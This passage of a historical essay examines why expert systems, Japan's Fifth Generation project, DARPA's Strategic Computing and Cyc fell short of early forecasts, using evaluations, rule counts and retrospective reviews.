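Ten years later, Feigenbaum came much closer to a theory of intelligence in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, written with Douglas Lenat. They argued that programs perform well mainly because of the specific knowledge they hold, and estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules are enough for competence in many useful tasks. The same number again, they thought, would go much of the way to full expertise. They also proposed a "Knowledge is All There Is Hypothesis", which holds that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated, undiscovered control method. This is an unusually explicit coverage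 premise, in which more knowledge is the only thing missing.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought intelligence required more than a collection of specialist domains. They argued that a problem solver in an unfamiliar situation also needs general knowledge to fall back on and analogies from distant fields. They estimated that a writer can assume any reader knows many hundreds of thousands of facts, perhaps a few million. Lenat's Cyc project set out to write such facts down.

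An overview of AI attached to a grant application by Lederberg ranked the field's work among the great intellectual achievements of science, because it explained "how a physical system can also embody mind". This claim was about what researchers had already understood and was not a forecast of when anyone would build a general machine.

### What the systems achieved

MYCIN did well in a blind test. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

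| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to a majority of raters | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

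MYCIN outscored the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so it is fair to say that it matched the specialists, which was still remarkable in 1979. However, the program worked from written case summaries, so a physician had already examined each patient and decided what to record. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use.

R1 checked customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let buyers choose their own components, so almost every computer it sold was unique, and orders often lacked essential parts. The company had failed several times to automate this checking before John McDermott built R1 for it at Carnegie Mellon University, as he describes in *The Formative Years*. In late 1979 six experts reviewed R1's work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix and nearly all at a finer level of detail than the human staff worked out. Digital began using R1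 in January 1980 and renamed it XCON.

According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, XCON was saving Digital an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and DuPont had 100 systems in use and 500 in development, saving about $10 million a year. If DuPont's savings came from the systems in use, each saved around $100,000 a year on average, which suggests many small tools and few artificial specialists. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from the late 1980s, gives higher figures for DuPont, with 200 systems running and 2,000 expected by 1990.

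It is hard to say how many expert systems people actually used. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote in 1987 that thousands had "mushroomed" in the past decade. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, published the same year, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal called their system one of "a very few" rule-based expert systems ever to go into operation. Both claims could be roughly right if most of the thousands were prototypes or small aids.

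### Brittleness, extraction and upkeep

Expert systems were *brittle*, meaning that they performed well inside their domain but made absurd mistakes just outside it. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program that diagnoses measles when given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on experience with other machines, and finally on switching the circuit off and on again. The skin program has no general knowledge to fall back on when its rules don't apply. MYCIN had the same limitation by design. The instructions in the 1978 *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* assume that the user has a patient who may have an infection.

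Getting knowledge out of experts was also slow, because experts don't hold their knowledge as explicit rules. John McDermott showed R1's output to Digital's specialists and waited for them to object. Each objection led to several new rules. When the prototype had 250 rules and could handle simple orders, he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. It had a third, because the special cases took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

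McDermott had also been lucky in his choice of task. The project nearly began with Digital's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. He thought that if it had, the company would probably never have adopted R1.

The worst problem was upkeep, since Digital kept changing its products.

| Date | Rules in R1/XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 |
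| September 1979 | about 750 |
| About 1981 | about 1,000 |
| About 1983 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

Wright (1993) reports Digital's estimate that 40 to 50% of the system's product knowledge changed every year. If the rules changed at the same rate, a base of 6,000 rules would need 2,400 to 3,000 revisions a year, or ten to twelve every working day. Digital eventually designed a new programming language to make the rules easier to change.

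Maintenance also required specially trained staff. In *R1 and Beyond*, an insider's account from Digital, Stephen Polit says the company's engineers took about a year, with much help from Carnegie Mellon, to learn to maintain XCON. Digital then set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. A forecaster who counts domains as they are finished will miss this cost, because finished domains still need updating. XCON is close to the worst case, though, because computer parts change faster than most subjects.

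### What the enthusiasm was about

Gaines, who organised workshops on expert systems, recalled that the field's 1985 conference in Los Angeles drew over 7,500 people and felt like a rock concert. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about narrow commercial products, though he calls the evidence mixed.

Muehlhauser's best evidence is how few people forecast general AI. A collection of published predictions contains only three from 1971 to 1992 about human-level AI or something like it, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated from computing power, and none seems to have had much to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser admits that the collection is not a complete or representative sample, but it should contain more predictions of general AI if there had been a boom in them.

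Business press coverage was also more cautious than its opening paragraphs suggested. A 1982 article in *Fortune* began with the question of whether AI was "on the threshold of a breakthrough" that would rank with the Industrial Revolution. It then described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work, and ended with a warning about exaggeration. Two years later the same writer said that expert systems had no more claim to intelligence than many conventional programs.

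The best evidence against Muehlhauser's view comes from spoken remarks. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) transcribes a 1984 panel at which Roger Schank of Yale described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer was thrilled that a computer could hold everything somebody knows and be "just like a person". Schank replied that nobody knew how to do that yet. The developer answered, "No, but that's what expert systems are." At the same panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University recalled that five years earlier AI people "used to go around talking about" cloning the human mind.

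Chandrasekaran's recollection is the more damaging of the two because it concerns researchers rather than a customer, but he named nobody and quoted no date for success. The developer had misunderstood what was already on sale and was not making a forecast. Two other panellists, John McDermott and the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop, had noticed that people with vague, grand ideas about AI became quite modest when asked what it could do for them. So Muehlhauser is right about the published forecasts, but some researchers and buyers talked as if much more was coming.

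### The 1984 "AI winter" panel

The panel met at the American AI association's conference in Austin, Texas. Its moderator, Drew McDermott, said that researchers who had been around for more than four years or so felt a "deep unease" about expectations. In the worst case he sketched for the next five years, the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan's Fifth Generation project would make no progress, every start-up would collapse, and researchers would rename their projects to escape the stigma. McDermott did not think this scenario, which some people already called the "AI Winter", was likely.

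Schank was gloomier, and worried about large companies whose new AI groups consisted of people who had read one book on the subject. He feared that when those groups failed, company presidents would complain to senior defence officials and research money would disappear. He also admitted that he had once told a colleague who accused him of promising too much that he could do it in ten years. Ten years had now passed, and he doubted that fifty would be enough.

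Others were calmer. John McDermott argued that customers who got something useful, though less than they had hoped for, would become better informed and keep paying. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expected a shakeout among companies but steady or rising government funding. An audience member said he couldn't see any successful expert systems other than R1 and asked for examples. McDermott named several but admitted that he didn't know how much most of them were used.

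Schank was closer to the truth. From 1987, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, many of the young companies failed, and DARPA cut its support. A field can evidently have such a bust without having promised general AI, if its products fall short of what investors expected.

### The premise that failed

Chandrasekaran blamed the extension premise. He said people saw a few working systems and concluded that "all it takes is more of the same", such as 30,000 rules instead of a few thousand. Within a single domain, though, more of the same often did work. R1, later called XCON, went from handling toy orders to real ones in five months and kept improving for years, at rising cost.

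The domain-by-domain argument fails mainly because a list of professions leaves out knowledge that no profession has to teach, such as the fact that cars don't catch measles. Adding a car-repair system alongside the skin-disease system would not help unless something could tell which one to consult, and that takes the common sense that both lack. Digital successfully linked XCON to a system that helped sales staff draw up orders and passed the orders on to it, but the programmers knew in advance exactly what had to pass between the two systems.

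MYCIN's test result shows how easy this gap was to miss. The program didn't know what a patient is, but the raters' scores could not show this. The raters had no reason to check, because any person who could match Stanford's specialists on ten hard cases of meningitis would know. At the 1984 panel, Schank said that programs needed a tremendous amount of knowledge, which people would have to put in "or else get them to learn them on their own". The second option eventually worked, when language models picked up a great deal of common sense from ordinary text.

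The expert-systems boom can hardly be scored as a forecast of general AI. Its leaders promised specialist programs and delivered some good ones, but nobody has produced a dated prediction from them that such programs would soon add up to a general intelligence. A count of failed forecasts of general AI should therefore exclude the boom. It is better evidence against the narrower inference that a machine that passes a professional's test can do the professional's job.

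## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1992

In October 1981, when companies were just starting to buy expert systems, a committee of Japanese engineers announced a plan for a new kind of computer to run such programs. Earlier generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, then transistors, then chips with more and more circuits. The fifth generation's basic operation would be drawing conclusions from stored knowledge instead of doing arithmetic. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) paid for the project, and a new laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), began work in April 1982.

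The announcement shocked computer scientists abroad. Gaines (1984), in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, wrote that they took it seriously because of Japan's record in cars and semiconductors. MITI's record in software was more relevant and much weaker. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, found that most of MITI's joint software projects had failed. One group of companies worked on a common programming language from 1966 to 1972 but never produced it. A ¥22 billion pattern-recognition project did better and helped companies make post-office machines that read addresses.

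It is debatable whether the plan was a forecast of general AI. JIPDEC (1982), the official summary by the agency that ran the planning committee, promised intelligence that would "approach that of a human being". The conference version, which Gaines quotes, has "match" instead of "approach". Neither version explains how anyone would measure this, and MITI paid for computers, programming languages and demonstration programs. JIPDEC also made a dated forecast that fifth-generation machines would be in wide use in the 1990s, raising productivity in farming and services and helping Japan cope with an ageing population. The dated forecast is the one to score, and human-like intelligence is better treated as a hope attached to it.

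### Three machines

The plan divided the new computer into three machines. An inference machine would reason, a knowledge-base machine would store and look up knowledge, and an interface machine would handle speech, pictures and everyday language. JIPDEC compared them to an ordinary computer's central processor, memory, and input and output devices. This is a decomposition by ability, but the planners based the divisions on the parts of a computer rather than on an account of what minds do.

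The plan had gaps. JIPDEC wanted the new computers to learn and form associations as people do, but the plan included no machine for learning. ICOT later studied how programs could infer general rules from examples, as one research topic among many. The plan did include a machine to store knowledge, but it didn't settle who would write that knowledge down. At the 1981 conference, C. Read, who directed a research organisation for the British banks, warned that unless this work started at once, people might end up with "the technical tools and no organised information to work on".

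The schedule gave ICOT three years to develop basic technologies, four to develop subsystems and three to build a complete prototype with about a thousand processors. MITI later added a year to the last stage. According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, ICOT wrote the detailed plan for each stage at the end of the previous one. A fair assessment therefore has to use the targets from 1981 and 1982, not the later ones.

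### How logic programming works

Logic programming was supposed to hold all this together, as the common language between the hardware and the software. In most programming, a programmer writes a sequence of instructions. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules and then asks a question, and the computer looks for a proof. ICOT started with Prolog, the best-known language of this kind. Here is a complete Prolog program:

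```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yumi).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

A three-line Prolog program can contain two facts, that Hana is a parent of Ken and that Ken is a parent of Yumi, and one rule, that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. To find Hana's grandchildren, a user types `grandparent(hana, Who)`. Prolog matches this query to the rule and sets X to Hana, which leaves two conditions to prove. It matches `parent(hana, Y)` to the first fact, so Y is Ken. Then it matches `parent(ken, Z)` to the second, so the answer is Yumi. The same program can also find Yumi's grandparents.

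Each of these matches counts as one logical inference, so the question takes three. ICOT measured the speed of its machines in logical inferences per second (LIPS). A machine running at 30,000 LIPS can answer about 10,000 questions like this one every second.

Logic looked like a good fit for parallel hardware, because programmers can write facts and rules without specifying the order in which a computer should use them. If there are several ways to prove something, separate processors can each try one. The grandparent rule is harder to split between processors, because both halves of the proof have to use the same person for Y.

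Prolog also does not distinguish "false" from "not known", which Gaines listed among the language's main problems. If someone asks whether Hana is a grandparent of Taro, it returns "no" even though the program contains nothing about Taro.

### Targets and results

The plan contained 27 projects, most of them with numerical targets. Gaines reviewed them in 1984 and found most reasonable. He thought the targets for translation, question answering and speech were not very demanding.

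| Part | Original target | Result by 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal inference machine | 100,000 to 1 million LIPS | The first PSI ran at 30,000 LIPS in December 1983; later models were several times faster |
| Parallel inference machine | About 1,000 processors, 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | Five PIM models, with up to 512 processors and probably about 100 million LIPS |
| Programming language | An extended Prolog, then a new logic language | Done (ESP, then KL1) |
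| Machine translation | 100,000 words, 90% accuracy, at most 30% of the cost of human translation | Not delivered |
| Question answering | 5,000 words and 10,000 rules | An experimental language-understanding program, DUALS |
| Typewriter that takes dictation | 10,000 words | Not delivered |
| Playing Go | Amateur first grade | Not reached |

The speed of the parallel machine is an estimate from figures by Koichi Furukawa, a leading researcher on the project, whose summary appears in Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. Furukawa forecast that one circuit board would reach about 20 million LIPS by 2000, a hundred times the PIM's speed. A PIM board held one processor, so each processor ran at about 200,000 LIPS. If 512 of them never had to wait for one another, together they would manage

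512 × 200,000 ≈ 100 million LIPS

which is the bottom of the target range. Furukawa still expected the top of the range, a billion, in about 2000.

The project's software changed direction. Prolog could not describe several processes running at once, so Kazunori Ueda of ICOT designed GHC, a new logic language that could. ICOT built its main language, KL1, on GHC and wrote an operating system, PIMOS, in KL1. Furukawa called GHC the project's most important achievement. When several rules fit, a GHC process commits to one and abandons the rest, whereas Prolog goes back and tries the others. GHC made parallel machines practical, but it lacked Prolog's automatic search for a proof, so programmers who wanted a search had to write it themselves.

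The project cost about ¥54 billion over 11 years, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts this to $417 million and counts around 100 young engineers. But Michard, who reviewed the closing conference, reports about 40 researchers at the start and 200 by 1992, including foreign visitors.

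### The verdicts of 1992 and 1993

ICOT invited foreign researchers to evaluate the project at its closing conference in June 1992. One was Ehud Shapiro, whose language, Concurrent Prolog, had influenced GHC. In *Report*, Shapiro (1992) described the session as "psychological warfare" by the "Logic Programming Mafia", whose members stood up one after another to urge MITI's officials to keep ICOT open.

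Criticism from such a friendly audience deserves extra weight. The speakers praised GHC and PIMOS, but most thought the hardware would matter less in the long run, and some called the spending on it a mistake. Shapiro thought ICOT had reached its technological goals, but that its applications had shown only that logic programming was practical, not its "conclusive superiority". He thought this was partly because of a lack of time, but mainly because ICOT had developed the applications in an artificial setting, without people who needed them.

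The most favourable review came from Philip Treleaven of University College London, who had worked briefly at ICOT. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven (1992) called the project a "major success" because it had pushed Japanese companies to take software seriously, which Treleaven thought had helped them overtake Europe's. It had also prompted European governments to pay for joint research by companies and universities, through programmes such as Britain's Alvey and the European Commission's ESPRIT. These benefits are real, but they have little to do with intelligent machines, and a project can produce them even if its central forecast fails.

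Treleaven also praised the plan, remarking that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" throughout would produce something almost identical to the plan for Japan's next big computing project. But if the plan reads equally well with either foundation, its list of parts can't have been much evidence that logic would work.

There was little outside criticism to balance these reviews. *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993) contains 58 pages of personal retrospectives, published in *Communications of the ACM*, but all nine contributors worked on logic programming, and several had been at ICOT, including its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi. The least enthusiastic official assessment came from Yuji Yamadori of JIPDEC, who wrote that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent".

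### Why the parts did not add up

One common explanation is that ICOT relied on special hardware just as cheap standard processors were overtaking it. There is good evidence that the hardware limited the project's influence. The 1992 reviewers agreed that few people could use ICOT's software because it ran only on ICOT's machines. A follow-on project then spent two years moving KL1 to ordinary Unix computers. Even so, some of the programs can't run today, according to *ICOT Free Software*, a page by AITEC, the institute that took over their distribution.

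This explains why hardly anyone adopted the technology, but not why it fell short of human intelligence. If slow hardware had been the obstacle, logic programs would have become intelligent when run on the faster standard processors that arrived within a few years.

The measure of progress was a bigger problem. LIPS counts steps of reasoning, whether or not the steps lead anywhere. Between the first PSI and the PIM, speed rose about 3,300-fold. In a search with ten options at every step, that buys only three or four extra steps in the same time, since

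10^3.5 ≈ 3,200

This is the combinatorial explosion that had defeated the early chess programs. An ordinary laptop now runs Prolog at more than ten million LIPS, and nobody thinks this makes it intelligent. LIPS was a sensible engineering target but a poor proxy for intelligence.

The choice of logic hurt the project most. Gaines pointed out in 1984 that people draw conclusions from vague, incomplete and even contradictory information, and withdraw those conclusions when they learn more. Standard logic does none of this well. Fuchi acknowledged the difficulty in an interview that Gaines quotes, saying that the logic people had worked out over 2,000 years was "not necessarily sufficient", but that there was only one solution at the time.

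Treleaven defended the choice in the same way, saying that neural networks were still "a good seven years away" when the project began. That defence is fair for reasoning but weaker for speech. Researchers at IBM, who relied more on statistics than on rules, had reported in 1978 that their system recognised 67% to 99% of what a single speaker said, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. By 1989 an American program, Dragon Dictate, could take dictation at 30 words a minute with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, once it had adapted to its user (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). Treleaven conceded that ICOT's hopes for speech were too ambitious, but others using a different method passed the target of 10,000 words before the project ended.

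The other missed targets were also met later by methods outside the plan. Go programs reached the level of a good amateur in the late 2000s by playing out huge numbers of random games, and translation programs became good by learning from examples. The plan's worst omission was therefore a learning machine.

The assembly premise held up better. PIM, KL1 and PIMOS worked together, an impressive result for a computer built from scratch. ICOT could combine the parts because it had designed all of them and knew what each had to pass to the others. It built the parallel computer for running logic programs that its design specified, but the parts of that computer turned out not to be the ones needed for intelligence.

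### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

The United States responded to Japan with a consortium of computer companies called MCC, later the first home of Cyc, and with a military programme that came close to stating the assembly premise outright. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) argued that separate advances in expert systems, vision, speech and chips could now be "jointly exploited". Engineers would combine modules the way a customer assembles a "component video system". Three applications would test the result: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for combat pilots, and a system to help manage battles for an aircraft carrier group. The plan promised human-like planning and reasoning in these roles, well short of general AI. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years, and Roland and Shiman put the extra spending over the decade to 1993 at $1 billion.

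Roland and Shiman conclude that "the connection failed", although many of the parts did well. Speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their 1983 goals, and the programme helped to produce some of the fastest parallel computers of the time. By the late 1980s the navy was using two planning programs from the battle-management project. DARPA cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, although the assistant had yielded some useful components. The biggest disappointments were vision and expert systems, which had looked the most promising at the start. DARPA had called the advances in expert systems "perhaps the most stunning". Programmers could get individual techniques to work, such as reasoning with uncertain evidence, but they couldn't combine them in one general-purpose system.

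Weak components also contributed to the failure, since a vehicle that can't reliably make out the road will fail however well engineers connect its parts. DARPA also never properly tested its plan for connecting them. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted long, and the directors kept changing while Congress cut the budget. Roland and Shiman suggest that at this level of basic research it is better to develop a broad range of capabilities and leave integration to others. DARPA later did roughly this with driverless vehicles, offering a prize and letting the entrants decide how to build them. In October 2005, twelve years after Strategic Computing ended, five vehicles completed its 132-mile desert race.

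## Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense, and in 1984 Douglas Lenat left Stanford to write it down. His project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia", and pronounced "psych"), began at MCC, a consortium of American computer companies, and became a separate company, Cycorp, in 1995. Lenat planned for his staff to type in facts too obvious to mention, such as that people have to be awake to eat, until Cyc had enough of them to learn the rest by reading.

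Cyc is an extreme case of decomposition, since it divides common sense into a million or more statements, but it is less clearly a forecast of general AI. In a lecture, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat gave the goal as "mental amplification", meaning tools that extend people's thinking as cars extend their legs. But he also gave a date for learning by reading. That date is the one to score, because a machine that could learn whatever people have written down would be a long step towards general AI.

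### Two programs that ran out of ideas

Lenat got the idea for Cyc from two of his own programs. The first was the Automated Mathematician (AM), which he wrote for his doctorate in the 1970s. It started with 78 basic concepts, such as sets, and 243 rules of thumb for making new ones, according to *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a newspaper profile of the project (Hiltzik, 2001). One rule was to look for the inverse of anything interesting, which led AM from multiplication to division. Another was to generalise any concept with very few examples. AM rated possible tasks by how promising they were and always did the highest-rated one next. It reached prime numbers, although Lenat had to recognise and name them. Then the concepts it produced got worse. AM went back to elementary arithmetic and finally printed a warning that no task on its list had a priority above 200 out of 1,000.

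Lenat worked out why AM's discoveries were limited. Each discovery drew on about two dozen rules, and each rule contributed to about two dozen discoveries. AM had a few hundred rules and couldn't invent more, so it could make only a few hundred discoveries.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could write new rules for itself. In 1981 it designed a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a game of space warfare, and won. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships, while EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured. It won again the next year, and the organisers told Lenat that they would cancel the tournament if he entered a third time. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win, since he had gone through the program's new rules every morning and thrown out the bad ones. EURISKO also eventually stopped making progress, because it needed rules for making new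 rules and had a limited number of them.

People don't seem to run down like this. Lenat thought this was because they can borrow ideas from anything else they know. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gives the example of a doctor who thinks of an infection as an invasion. Generals sometimes send infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, and if medicine has no equivalent, the comparison suggests looking for one. The paper also argues that learning gets easier as knowledge grows, because most new facts are variations on old ones. It argues that earlier programs failed to learn much from text because they started with almost no knowledge.

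AM and EURISKO are weak evidence for this theory, which depended on there being a critical mass of knowledge beyond which learning would sustain itself. Neither program had come near such a mass. They showed that a program with few rules eventually stops making discoveries, but not that one with many rules would keep going. By Lenat's own arithmetic, a program with ten times as many rules would make about ten times as many discoveries and then stop too.

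### How Cyc uses a fact

John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, suggested a good test case to Lenat's team: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death, though neither fact is in the text. Here are two simplified rules that would let a program work this out, in the style of the logical language that Cyc came to use:

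```
(implies (saddenedBy ?PERSON ?EVENT) (awareOf ?PERSON ?EVENT))
(implies (awareOf ?PERSON ?EVENT) (aliveAfter ?PERSON ?EVENT))
```

The words with question marks are blanks for the program to fill in. If someone enters `(saddenedBy Wellington DeathOfNapoleon)`, the program uses the first rule to conclude that Wellington was aware of Napoleon's death. It then applies the second rule to that conclusion and infers that Wellington was alive afterwards.

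Explaining why Wellington would have heard of Napoleon's death took far more knowledge. If Napoleon's barber had died that day instead, nobody would expect Wellington to know. So the team needed rules stating that newspapers report what happens to famous people, that enemies take an interest in each other, and that news travelled between European countries. To explain why anyone passes news on, they entered a hierarchy of human motives, including curiosity and the wish to seem important.

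The second rule is false in a ghost story, where the dead can grieve. Nearly all common sense has such exceptions. *CYC*, a progress report (Lenat 1995), gives the example that people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts. In total darkness they can't see noses, and during heart surgery they can see hearts. The team at first put every assertion into one pool, where such statements contradicted each other. They later divided the pool into *microtheories*, or contexts, each with its own assumptions, such as that there is enough light and everyone present can see. An assertion can move from one context to another only if its assumptions go with it. Cyc could then store both the assertion that Dracula is a vampire, in a context for fiction, and the assertion that vampires don't exist, in a context for the physical world.

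A comment below *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) recalls an example from a 1993 television documentary. Cyc contained the facts that people have no electrical parts and that a shaver in someone's hand is in some sense part of that person. Its next question was, in effect, whether a man named Fred was still a person while he was shaving.

The team also gave up the numerical certainty factors that MYCIN had used. Dozens of people were making up figures such as 0.99982 for hundreds of thousands of rules, and small differences between these invented numbers determined which rule prevailed. Cyc instead treated each assertion as true by default, recorded that some were less likely than others, and weighed arguments for and against a conclusion.

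Contexts keep contradictory statements separate, but a program still has to work out which context applies. Dreyfus raised much the same difficulty in 1965, when he argued that people use the situation to settle what words mean and that programs could not do this.

### The forecasts and the outcome

Common sense can be written down by hand only if there is a limited amount of it. Lenat and his colleagues proposed to test this by tracking how many new common-sense entries each encyclopedia article required. In the autumn of 1985, each article they encoded required dozens. They guessed that after a few thousand articles they would need only about one new entry for every ten articles. If the number didn't fall, they wrote, they would need new tools and perhaps a new way of organising the knowledge.

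They also estimated the work. A one-volume desk encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day and 200 working days a year, that makes

30,000 ÷ 200 = 150 person-years

The *Encyclopædia Britannica* has nine times as many articles, and they are five times as long on average, so it would take about 6,750. They allowed roughly ten years for the desk encyclopedia and suggested that Cyc might read some of the last articles itself.

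Later accounts of the plan gave different dates. Cycorp's *Common Sense Reasoning* (2006) describes three stages of about ten years each: entering knowledge by hand, learning from language, and then discovery. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat said that one reason for selling Cyc commercially was "the doneness of Cyc", since most of what remained to be added belonged to specialist fields.

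| When | Knowledge | Work | Learning by reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meeting, 1983 | No figure | 1,000 to 3,000 person-years | No date |
| Mid-1980s estimate | At least 250,000 rules, perhaps double | At least 1,000 person-years, perhaps double | No date |
| Lenat and colleagues, 1985 | A desk encyclopedia and the common sense behind it | About 150 person-years for the articles | Perhaps within ten years |
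| Lenat, 1995 | About 1 million axioms entered | 100 person-years spent | From the mid-1990s |
| *Common Sense Reasoning*, 2006 | No figure | 200 to 1,000 person-years per stage | Second of three ten-year stages |
| Outcome by 2023 | 25 to 30 million rules or assertions | About 2,000 person-years | Never replaced hand entry |

Cyc contained more than 25 million rules and took more than 2,000 years of human work, according to a *New York Times* obituary quoted in *Douglas B. Lenat* (Erdem, 2023). Yuxi Liu, in an essay that Tsai quotes, roughly agrees, putting the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

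The forecast of effort looks much better than the forecast of results. The 2,000 person-years of work on Cyc were double the estimate of 1,000 and in the middle of the 1983 range. However, the early estimates were for the work needed to finish, and Cycorp did that much work without reaching the stage at which Cyc would learn mostly by reading. The total therefore reflects how long people kept funding Cyc rather than how much work common sense requires.

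The estimate of the number of rules was too low by a factor of at least 50, but this matters less than it seems because the same knowledge could take a few entries or a great many, depending on how the staff wrote it down. Lenat called the exact count a red herring. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, for example, and one general rule that any two are normally separate replaced about a million statements such as that surgeons are rarely masons. The growth from 1.4 million assertions in 2001 to some 30 million is therefore only weak evidence that common sense has no limit, particularly since many of the additions may have been specialist knowledge. But it doesn't support the prediction by Lenat and his co-authors that growth would level off.

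Lack of staff might excuse the first missed date, since by 1995 the project had used only a tenth of the labor that the lowest estimate called for. Lenat wrote that year that Cyc was approaching the point where it could support learning from language, and that his hopes for the next ten years were "very high". Hiltzik reports 500 person-years and $50 million by 2001, and the project had used 2,000 person-years by the time Lenat died in 2023, but reading still hadn't become the main way to add knowledge. In 2016 Lucid, the company then selling Cyc, was adding knowledge by interviewing experts and going through clients' documents, much as builders of expert systems had done in the 1980s.

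According to the *New York Times* obituary, Lenat knew that the project could take "decades — perhaps centuries", but in 1985 he and his co-authors gave a horizon of about one decade. They were careful in other ways, and described what they would do if each milestone failed. By the time of Hiltzik's profile, Lenat had described Cyc as a 20-year detour. In a later talk, *Computers versus Common Sense*, he asked why there was still no HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and promised a realistic timetable.

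### Tests by outsiders

Few outsiders tested Cyc. In the best-known visit, Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, spent two and a half hours with the system and one of its engineers in 1994. Hiltzik, who misdates the visit to 1984, reports that Pratt was impressed by how well Cyc spotted inconsistencies between databases. It did much worse on Pratt's own questions, such as "Can people run?" and "How big is the Earth?"

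The programmer Hal Finney (2001) summarised Pratt's report in a mailing-list message, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*. Cyc contained the fact that bread is food, but not that bread isn't a drink. It contained the relative sizes of the planets, but not their actual sizes. It also contained the facts that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but nothing connecting hunger to starvation.

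Pratt thought the problem was retrieval, and told Hiltzik that "Cyc didn't know what it knew". Cycorp's programmers later told him they had fixed this. Finney thought Cyc could generally answer a question only if somebody had entered the particular fact. The examples support Finney's view, since no search method will find a link between hunger and starvation that nobody has entered and no rule implies. They also show how the assembly premise can fail inside a knowledge base. Each fact was correct, but common sense depends heavily on the connections between facts, and there are many more possible connections than facts.

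By Finney's count, Cyc had about half a million rules at the time and nearly three times as many in 2001. Finney doubted that the increase was enough to change the result, because the questions Pratt had brought were so far beyond the system that they barely started on the list.

Cyc did far better in a Pentagon test in July 1998. A dozen other AI systems took part, and each team had 300 pages of difficult material to encode before its system answered strategic questions about it. According to the company, Cyc scored higher than all the others put together. This is impressive if true, but as Finney pointed out, the test didn't measure common sense. The testers supplied the relevant knowledge and trained staff typed it in, whereas a system needs common sense for questions nobody has prepared it to answer.

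### Critics and defenders

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made one of the earliest detailed criticisms in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" (1991), a reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum. Smith argued that the meaning of a statement depends on how someone uses it and on that person's involvement with the world, so a store of explicit statements can't contain all of its own meaning. This objection challenges the coverage premise, and adding more statements wouldn't answer it. Lenat's 1985 plan left out perceptual knowledge, such as what scenes look like. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Hiltzik that intelligence is about making decisions with imperfect knowledge, and that he didn't believe it depended on a vast number of facts.

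Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who share Lenat's view that common sense is essential, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do. This was a serious gap after thirty years, because it left the number of assertions as the main public measure of progress. That number is a poor proxy for common sense, as Lenat's own remark about red herrings implies.

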